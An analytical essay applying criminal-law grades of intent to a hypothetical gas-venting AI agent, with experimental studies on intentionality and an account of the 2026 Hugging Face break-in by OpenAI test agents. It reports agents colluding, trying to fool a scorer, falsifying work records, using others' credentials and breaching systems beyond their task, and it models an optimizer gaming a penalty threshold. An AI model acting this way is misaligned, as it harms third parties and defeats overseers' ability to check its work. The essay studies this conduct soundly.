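The difference between purpose and knowledge can still matter when the harm doesn't happen. Suppose the villagers have all gone to a fair on the day the agent vents north, and the inspectors are away on a training course on the day it vents south, so nobody falls ill on either day. Did the agent attempt to injure anyone?

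Under the Model Penal Code, someone who acts in the belief that his conduct will cause a result can be guilty of attempting it, so the agent attempted to injure both the inspectors and the villagers. New Jersey's *Criminal attempt* statute adapts the Code's wording but leaves out belief, so for crimes defined by a result the person must act "with the purpose of causing such result". Under that statute, the agent attempted to injure only the inspectors. Hawaii's *Criminal Attempt* statute, in its 1999 text, covers conduct "intended or known to cause" the result, and a 2017 draft by the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission would also have accepted a belief that the result was practically certain. Lawmakers have therefore disagreed about whether the distinction between means and side effects should matter even in the law of attempt.

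In New Jersey, a prosecutor would have to prove the agent's purpose. Model instructions from the New Jersey Courts allow jurors in an attempted murder case to infer a person's purpose from the circumstances, including the weapon and the number and nature of the wounds. The agent's two ducts carry the same gas, which causes the same illness in both groups, so such evidence wouldn't distinguish the villagers from the inspectors. The best evidence would be the 2 units in the agent's calculation.

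Jurors who saw the agent's calculation might still disagree about the case in which the wind always blows south. The agent gains from the inspectors' illness, but it would have vented without that gain. It is unclear whether "conscious object" covers a welcome result that the person didn't need. This makes no difference for murder, because the illness is certain either way.

### What better prediction does to the grades

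Recklessness requires an intermediate probability of harm, and an agent that predicts well rarely assigns one. Suppose a pipe leaks in 5 per cent of the weeks when the plant runs at high pressure, and engineers can install a sensor that warns of a leak before the week begins.

| Sensor | Weeks with a warning | Chance of a leak after a warning | Chance of a leak without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | – | 5% |
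| Detects 90% of leaks, with a false alarm in 1% of other weeks | 5.45% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Detects 99.9% of leaks, with a false alarm in 0.01% of other weeks | 5.0% | 99.8% | 0.005% |

If the agent ignores the warnings, the campers suffer as many leaks as before, but the agent's grade of fault changes. Without a sensor, it is reckless every week. With the best sensor, it takes almost no risk in 95 per cent of weeks and knowingly makes the campers ill in the other 5 per cent. Recklessness disappears as predictions approach 0 or 1. Negligence also disappears if the model becomes complete, because the agent has no risk left to overlook.

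Purpose and knowledge would remain distinct even if the agent could predict everything. All the harms it caused would then be certain, but it would still gain only from the inspectors' illness. The distinction would matter less in court, however. Under the English rule, such an agent could be found to have intended every death it caused, and under the Code it would have caused each one at least knowingly.

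An agent that gets better at prediction won't necessarily get better at predicting the harms it is reckless about. A leak doesn't affect output, so if using the sensor would lower the agent's score by 0.01 units, the agent won't use it. It has no reason to add fog to its model either. It will study the inspectors closely, because their movements affect its score. An outcome-ranking agent may therefore predict the harms it seeks very accurately but its side effects only vaguely, so recklessness and negligence would remain possible for those side effects. If its owners were punished more for knowing harm than for reckless harm, and the agent took that into account, it might even do better without the sensor. The Code addresses some deliberate ignorance by treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but this rule applies to whether a fact exists, not to whether a result will follow.

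A better model can also change a harm's grade of fault from knowledge to purpose, as when the agent discovers that the villagers' illness yields a benefit of 0.02 units. The Code doesn't specify how much a person must gain from a result before it becomes his object.

### Judging only risks and reasons

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan would reduce the four grades of fault to one, recklessness. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they argue that a person's fault depends on the risks he believes he is imposing on others and his reasons for imposing them. Somebody who harms knowingly takes a very large risk, and somebody who harms purposely takes a risk for a very bad reason. They don't count negligence as fault, because a person who isn't aware of a risk hasn't chosen to impose it.

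This is close to expected-utility reasoning. Let *p* be the probability the person assigns to a harm, *h* how bad the harm would be for others, and *b* the good he expects to do by taking the risk. A simple version of the view would find the risk unjustified when

*p* × *h* > *b*

A 5 per cent chance of making 100 campers ill then counts the same as making 5 villagers ill for certain, if the reasons are equally good. Under the Code, the first would be reckless and the second knowing.

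The formula weighs other people's interests, so an agent that gave those interests their proper weight would always pass the test. The plant agent fails because its utility leaves them out, and it fails for the villagers and the campers in the same way. It does nothing culpable to the farmers, because it does not know that it is putting them at risk.

The case of the inspectors shows where adding up risks and benefits stops being enough. Venting south gains 5 units over filtering, and venting north gains 3. If all benefits count, making inspectors ill is easier to justify than making the same number of villagers ill. If we leave out the 2 units that come from the illness, the two are equally bad. To judge the harm to the inspectors worse, we have to count the reason itself against the act. Alexander and Ferzan's view can do this because it considers reasons, but we then need to know whether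 the harm was a means, which is much of what the grade of purpose was for.

In *Retributivism Refined*, a review of the book, Simons asks whether its theory is the work of "consequentialists in retributivist clothing". The book presents the theory as retributivist, meaning that people should be punished because they deserve it, whereas consequentialists judge by results. Simons also concludes that recklessness can't be the only criterion of fault. But unlike a ranking of outcomes, the theory judges a person's reasons as well as what he expected to happen.

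### Harm held in reserve

An agent may plan a harm that it hopes not to need. The leading American case on this is the Supreme Court's *Holloway v. United States* (1999). Holloway and an accomplice stole cars at gunpoint. The accomplice testified that they planned not to hurt the drivers, but that he would have used his gun on anyone who gave him a "hard time". The federal crime of carjacking required an "intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The Court held, seven to two, that an intent to harm the driver *if necessary* was enough, reasoning that requiring an unconditional intent would exclude most of the conduct that Congress obviously wanted to prohibit.

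Under a similar rule in the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. A man who picks up a coat, meaning to keep it only if it turns out to be his own, doesn't have the purpose of stealing. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Holloway*, objected that federal criminal law, unlike some state codes, has no general provision of this kind. Katyal (1996), in *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose*, criticises the Code for treating conditional and unconditional purposes as equivalent.

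Suppose the agent first tries to empty the inspectors' post with a false fire alarm, which works nine times in ten, and sends in gas only if the inspectors stay. By the reasoning in *Holloway*, it intends to harm them from the moment it sounds the alarm, even when they leave and nobody is hurt. If the alarm instead had a one-in-ten chance of releasing toxic gas by accident, the inspectors would be in the same danger, but the agent would be reckless at most.

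When an outcome-ranking agent chooses a policy for all circumstances at the start, the policy almost always includes conditional harms, which are instructions to harm people wherever that would raise the score. An agent that is filtering its gas because both ducts are closed may have an instruction to gas the inspectors if the southern duct opens. *Holloway* doesn't make this a crime, because the intent has to accompany a wrongful act, and the court looked at the defendant's state of mind at the moment he demanded or took the car. The filtering agent hasn't done anything wrong, but its instruction is still a good reason not to open the duct.

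An agent that recalculates at every step may not have such an instruction. If it never considered that the alarm might fail, it sounds the alarm without the purpose of using gas, although it will use gas as soon as it sees the inspectors still at their post. *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes* discusses the reverse case, a person who has no conditions in mind but would in fact stop in some circumstance. The law treats such a person's purpose as sufficient for attempts and other crimes that are complete before the harm occurs. The recalculating agent would in fact use gas but does not yet have that purpose, so a rule about states of mind does not cover it until the alarm fails.

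### A formal definition of oblique intent

Bentham called foreseen but unwanted consequences obliquely intentional, and English lawyers still use the term *oblique intent* for results that a person foresaw as virtually certain but didn't aim at. Ashton turns this into a definition that a program could apply, starting from an example used by the Law Commission, which reviews English law. The owner of an aircraft puts a bomb on it to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die but knows that they will if the bomb explodes. Under the guarantee test, he intends the payout but not the deaths. Ashton considers this the right result for direct intent but thinks it would be unacceptable for the law to stop there.

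The definition uses a threshold *C* between 0 and 1. Suppose that an agent does *a* and directly intends some result *r*. It then obliquely intends a side effect *s*, which must not be one of the things it directly intends, if either

P(*s*, if the agent does *a*) > *C*

or

P(*s*, if the agent does *a* and *r* comes about) > *C*

With the southern duct closed, the agent at the plant vents north and directly intends the extra output. The villagers fall ill with probability 1, both overall and in the cases where the agent gets that output. Both probabilities are above any possible threshold, so the agent obliquely intends their illness. When the agent directly intends the inspectors' absence, it can't also obliquely intend it.

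The second condition covers plans that will probably fail. If the aircraft owner's bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if his plan succeeds. In the campers' case, suppose the threshold is 0.95. If a pipe bursts 5 per cent of the time at high pressure, whatever the output, the agent doesn't obliquely intend the leak. Now suppose the plant reaches high pressure in only one week out of twenty, and always leaks when it does. The campers face the same 5 per cent risk, but the agent obliquely intends the leak because it is certain if the agent succeeds.

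Neither condition refers to the agent's utility, which Ashton suggests may make the definition easier to apply. This also makes the result less sensitive to small benefits. The villagers' illness is directly intended if it is worth 0.02 units to the agent, and obliquely intended if it is worth nothing or less, but nobody has to find out which is true where oblique intent is enough for a conviction. The definition still depends partly on utility, because the agent must directly intend something, and identifying it requires the guarantee test or one like it.

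The result also depends on how we describe the harm. Suppose the gas gives each of 20 inspectors an independent 20 per cent chance of scarred lungs. That is far below 0.95 for any particular inspector, but the probability that at least one of them is scarred is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 98.8 per cent. So the agent obliquely intends that somebody will be scarred, but does not obliquely intend that any particular inspector will be.

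A threshold is also easy for an optimizer to exploit. Suppose the designers deduct 5 units whenever the agent directly or obliquely intends to make people ill, with *C* set at 0.95. The score for venting north then falls from 101 to 96, so the agent filters the gas instead, which scores 98. But if it could dilute the gas before venting, losing 0.1 units and lowering the probability of illness to 0.94, it would avoid the deduction and score 100.9. Over 100 such choices, about 94 villages would fall ill, and the agent would not have obliquely intended any of the illnesses. A human defendant could in principle do the same, but few people could calculate their risks that finely.

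### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, doubt that courts should look for an AI system's intentions, because they think current AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do. If liability depends on intention, people could escape it by having a program do what they would otherwise have done themselves. They argue that the responsible parties are always the people and companies who design, train and use the program, and that replacing a human worker with an AI should not reduce the care anyone owes to others.

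They propose two legal techniques already used for people. One is to hold those responsible for the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, even where a person would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose. For example, a language model asked to list a person's crimes may list crimes that never happened. They argue that a court should ask whether the model's designers took reasonable steps to prevent such answers, as it would with a defective product, because it makes no sense to ask whether the model lied.

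The other technique is to presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. American law on civil wrongs already does something like this to people. If someone acts knowing that a result is certain or substantially certain to follow, the law treats him as if he had wanted it. Ayres and Balkin's presumption goes further, because a consequence can be foreseeable without being certain. At the plant, it would cover the inspectors, the villagers and the campers. If a reasonable person could have foreseen the reaction with fog, it would also cover the farmers, and all four grades of fault would be treated as intent.

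The presumption resembles a 1961 English rule that Parliament later abolished. Under that rule, a man could be guilty of murder even if the harm never entered his mind. Ayres and Balkin answer that the law considers people's mental states mainly to protect their liberty, including the freedom to speak without fear of punishment for an honest mistake. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't hold back speech out of fear. This argument doesn't depend on whether programs have intentions, so it would apply equally to the plant agent, even though that agent's calculation shows which harms it seeks.

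A law meant to deter works less well if it ignores that information. Suppose the plant's owner has to pay *D* units whenever the gas makes a group of people ill, and the agent takes this into account. The agent filters if *D* is more than 3 when the southern duct is closed, but when the duct is open it goes on gassing the inspectors unless *D* is more than 5. Damages that only compensate the victims would be the same for both groups if they were equally ill, and any amount between 3 and 5 would protect the villagers from a side effect but fail to protect the inspectors. A court could set damages above 5 in every case, or set them higher when the agent benefited from the harm itself. The second option would require the court to find out what the harm was worth to the agent.

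## Experiments on people and evidence from AI systems

To determine how much an agent valued a harm, a court may have to rely on someone's judgment of what the agent was trying to do. Jurors already make such judgments about people. Experiments on how ordinary people make them suggest that the everyday idea of doing something intentionally depends on more than a person's reasons.

### The chairman who doesn't care

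Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two versions of a short story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers. The second version is the same, except that the program helps the environment.

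Knobe then repeated the experiment with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. The lieutenant's order moves his soldiers either into the enemy's line of fire, where some of them die, or out of it.

| Story | Harmful effect: people who called it intentional | Helpful effect: people who called it not intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | 82% | 77% |
| Lieutenant | 77% | 70% |

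The chairman has the same reason for acting in both versions, which differ only in whether the effect on the environment is good or bad. He would have started the program whatever it did to the environment, so the harm and the help are both side effects under the guarantee test.

Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had earlier concluded that people call an effect intentional only if somebody was trying to bring it about. Knobe now gave up that conclusion. The philosopher Alfred Mele had held that it is always wrong to say a person brought about a side effect intentionally, but he withdrew this claim after reading an early version of the paper.

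Knobe suggested that the difference might arise because people are more willing to blame than to praise. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when the effect was harmful, but 1.4 for praise when it was helpful. The more praise or blame somebody gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional (the correlation was 0.53). But this correlation doesn't show that blame leads people to call an effect intentional, since people might also blame the chairman more because they think he harmed the environment intentionally.

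### Blame, badness or choice?

Other researchers found the same pattern in young children, in Hindi speakers and in stories as minor as a man whose early-morning mowing affects his neighbour's sleep. Ndubuisi and Byrne (2013), in *Intentionality and Choice*, review these studies along with several cases that are awkward for explanations based on morality:

| Case | Moral judgment | Did people call the effect intentional? |
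|---|---|---|
| A drunk driver loses control and injures a family | They blamed him | No |
| A dentist causes pain during necessary treatment | They didn't blame him | Yes |
| A planner's clean-up of toxic waste increases joblessness | They thought joblessness was bad | No |
| A chairman raises one branch's profits and lowers another's | They didn't think the loss was bad | Yes |

The drunk driver is the weakest of these examples because he never chose a plan that included the injuries. The others are better evidence that blame and badness are not the whole explanation.

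Ndubuisi and Byrne propose that people call an effect intentional when they can easily imagine the person choosing otherwise. A harmful side effect gives the chairman a dilemma between pursuing his goal and avoiding the harm, so readers imagine him turning the program down. A helpful side effect gives him no reason to turn it down, so that alternative doesn't come to mind. In an earlier study, Byrne found that the gap between the two cases widened when people first had to imagine how things could have turned out differently.

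In their first experiment, 60 students in Dublin read new versions of the story. Half read about an aid charity whose program would save more people from starvation but harm the environment. The other half read about a company whose program would reduce a rival's profits. Each student also read a version of their story in which the side effect was helpful. Both groups rated the harm as more intentional than the help, even though the charity's goal was very good and the harm to the rival was fairly ordinary.

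The second experiment tested the idea about choice more directly. Forty students read about a chairman who either switches to a new program or stays with the old one. The design relied on the assumption that doing nothing looks less like a choice. When the chairman switched, the students rated harm as more intentional than help. When he stayed with the old program, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

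This supports the explanation only weakly. If harm from inaction looks less like a choice, the students should have rated it as less intentional than harm from action, but they rated the two about the same. Each group also had at most 20 students, too few to conclude from a non-significant result that a difference has disappeared.

Oddly, the dilemma in the original story exists only for readers who care about the environment, because the chairman doesn't care about it. If Ndubuisi and Byrne are right, people judge whether he acted intentionally partly by considering what would have made *them* hesitate.

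### Sorting an AI's harms by intuition

The agent that vents gas north while the southern duct is closed is much like the chairman, since it gains nothing from the villagers' illness. If people judged machines as they judge the chairman, most would probably say that the agent made the villagers ill intentionally. They would presumably also say that it made the inspectors ill intentionally when it vents south to get rid of them.

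Now suppose the northern gas made nobody ill but killed a pest and saved the villagers' crops. Saving the crops would play no part in the agent's calculation, just as the illness played none. Going by Knobe's results, though, most people would say that the agent didn't help the villagers intentionally. They would group the villagers' illness with the inspectors' illness, although it played the same part in the agent's reasoning as the crops.

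The intuition may be a reasonable way to hold people responsible for harms they knew about and ignored, and Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume that a program intends its foreseeable consequences would have a similar effect. But the intuition is a poor guide to what the agent will do next. Somebody who thinks the agent is making the villagers ill on purpose may expect it to stop a delivery of gas masks, but the agent has no reason to do that.

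Knobe asked people whether the chairman acted "intentionally", as did Ndubuisi and Byrne. A better way to learn whether a harm was a means is to ask what the agent would have done if the harm were going to happen anyway. Researchers can sometimes test this with an AI system by putting it in that situation.

### A coin and a video game

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version of their test to other researchers' published experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which a character collects a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In the standard version, the character starts at the left end of the level and the coin is always at the right end. An agent trained on this version learned to run to the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and ran on, so by the behavioural definition it didn't intend to get the coin.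 A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, went after the coin wherever it was. When the coin was in front of this agent, it stopped heading for the end of the level, so by the same definition it did intend to get the coin.

In the standard version, both agents pick up the coin at the end of the level. The first agent did so only as a side effect of reaching the end, although the game was designed around collecting the coin. Nobody could have learned this by watching it play the standard version, because running to the end and going for the coin require the same moves. A harm that always accompanies an agent's goal would be just as hard to classify as a means or a side effect by observation alone.

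The definition requires finding the smallest *set* of outcomes that would change the agent's behaviour, but Ward and colleagues say that checking every set isn't feasible in practice. The experiment therefore shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level might also have run on, just as the plant agent with the wind fixed southward would still vent if the inspectors were leaving anyway.

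### GPT-4 and the explosive

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They changed the prompt to say that some outcome was already settled and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed.

In one conversation, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. If he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him medical help.

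In another experiment, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, and went back to the fruit once the user had said "monkey". By the test, it intended "monkey" as a means and didn't intend "apple".

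The test gives a strange result in a third case. At a user's request, GPT-4 translates a French text that contains instructions for making C-4, an explosive. If the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. Because it would not have translated the text for someone who already had this knowledge, on a simple reading of the definition GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make the explosive.

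Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach him, much as Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle when he ran over a pedestrian. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the mention of C-4 made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. In that case, they think, teaching him may have been intentional.

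The problem is that the added sentence both established that the user knew how to make the explosive and named it. A control could separate these effects. If GPT-4 also refused when the user wrote only that the text was about C-4, without claiming to know how to make it, the original refusal would be no evidence that GPT-4 had wanted to teach him. Mentioning the ambulance may similarly have two effects, since the model learns from it that help is coming and that somebody has taken the emergency seriously.

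Ward and colleagues' proof assumes an optimal agent. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to one because it adapts to so many tasks, but they acknowledge that its replies can depend on subtle features of the prompt. They present the conversations as demonstrations, and these early results are better evidence that researchers can run the test on a language model than that its answers are reliable.

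### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw, and each was supposed to work alone.

Early reports by Fortune (2026) and The Decoder said, respectively, that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and that they had broken in to steal solutions. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including their written reasoning.

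According to METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw didn't let anybody into the software. They soon found a general way to produce the correct final answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They hoped private data at Hugging Face would help.

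OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and METR thinks the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. The attack was therefore a means of getting past an obstacle that existed only in the agents' beliefs. Someone who knew how the test worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have seen no point in the attack.

The agents' situation was also close to a natural guarantee test. They attacked even though they already had a way to get the final answers, so they can't have wanted only the answers. But a worked solution that used the specified flaw would still have been useful to them, which makes the two motives hard to separate.

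METR's investigators had AI systems sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
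| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for about 30 per cent. METR says it did not have time to check this sorting carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

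### Which parts of the harm were means?

The agents were trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of them worked on it, divided up the tasks and kept going when something failed. OpenAI's technical report calls the models' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", but they were unintended only in the sense that nobody at OpenAI wanted them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them more accurately as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

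The damage to the company is different, because METR's account gives no sign that the agents gained anything from Hugging Face's losses as such. The company lost control of private data and had to secure its systems. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's own account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This resembles the plant agent that pumps a lake dry and leaves the villagers without water, in that the taking is a means and the loss is a side effect.

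Hugging Face's and OpenAI's automated security checks were obstacles to the agents, as the inspectors are at the plant, so defeating the checks was also a means to the agents' goal. METR found that the agents reasoned very often about getting around such checks, usually when one blocked their next step, and only rarely about hiding from people.

A few agents treated the harm as a reason against acting. One considered the attack malicious, so it stayed out. Another continued but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. METR concludes that such concerns only rarely limited what the agents did. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, contrary to Fortune's suggestion that they may not have thought of it as cheating. One agent wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

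### How far to trust the agents' reasoning

METR relied mostly on written reasoning, which may leave out some of what led a model to act. There is some reason to think the reasoning was candid here. The agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained small tests of how to do this. But they made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

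The analysis is weaker evidence than the reasoning. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it summarised a deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making the deception clear. The model's account of the agents' motives may therefore be too charitable.

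METR also couldn't run the kind of test Ward and colleagues describe. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so METR couldn't give the model a description of the scorer and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. Even that experiment might mislead, because most agents had several reasons for the attack, and an agent that already understood the scorer might still have gone looking for solutions.

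The incident included one accidental experiment. An agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems also ran the software in the test. It sent other agents to find out, and when they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if access was only a means. However, its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead. Most of the other leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, so nobody knows whether they would have left once they had what they wanted.

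### From these agents to the ideal one

Some of the agents' reasoning looks like a calculation of expected utility. One agent dropped a plan to interfere with the scoring after estimating that it would help in less than 5 per cent of cases, while the risk of failing its own task might be more than 20 per cent. But each of these calculations compared taking one step with not taking it, and none of the agents scored every available plan. METR found that many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something interesting.

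Several of the agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so they were not all pursuing their own scores. An outcome-ranking agent that valued only its own result would never do this, though one that valued the number of agents that passed might. We need to know an agent's goal to judge whether a harm is a means to it, and these agents' goals aren't entirely clear, whereas the plant agent's goal is stipulated.

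OpenAI's technical report describes earlier events in which the agents' tasks had nothing to do with ExploitGym or its scorer. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach, and it tried to get around the restrictions on its internet access. A few days later, another agent needed a protein database file and used somebody else's credentials to look for it on Hugging Face. Agents therefore tried to get past barriers for the sake of quite different tasks, much as one would expect from instrumental convergence.

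But the July agents may not have worked this out afresh. OpenAI says that the internal model had been trained during the period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet in ways nobody had planned. If the training rewarded this, the model may have formed a habit of breaking out whether or not it helped. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate how such motives arise from training and deployment. One way to tell whether breaking out was a habit or a means to an end would be to give the same model tasks in which outside access plainly didn't help, and see whether it still broke out.
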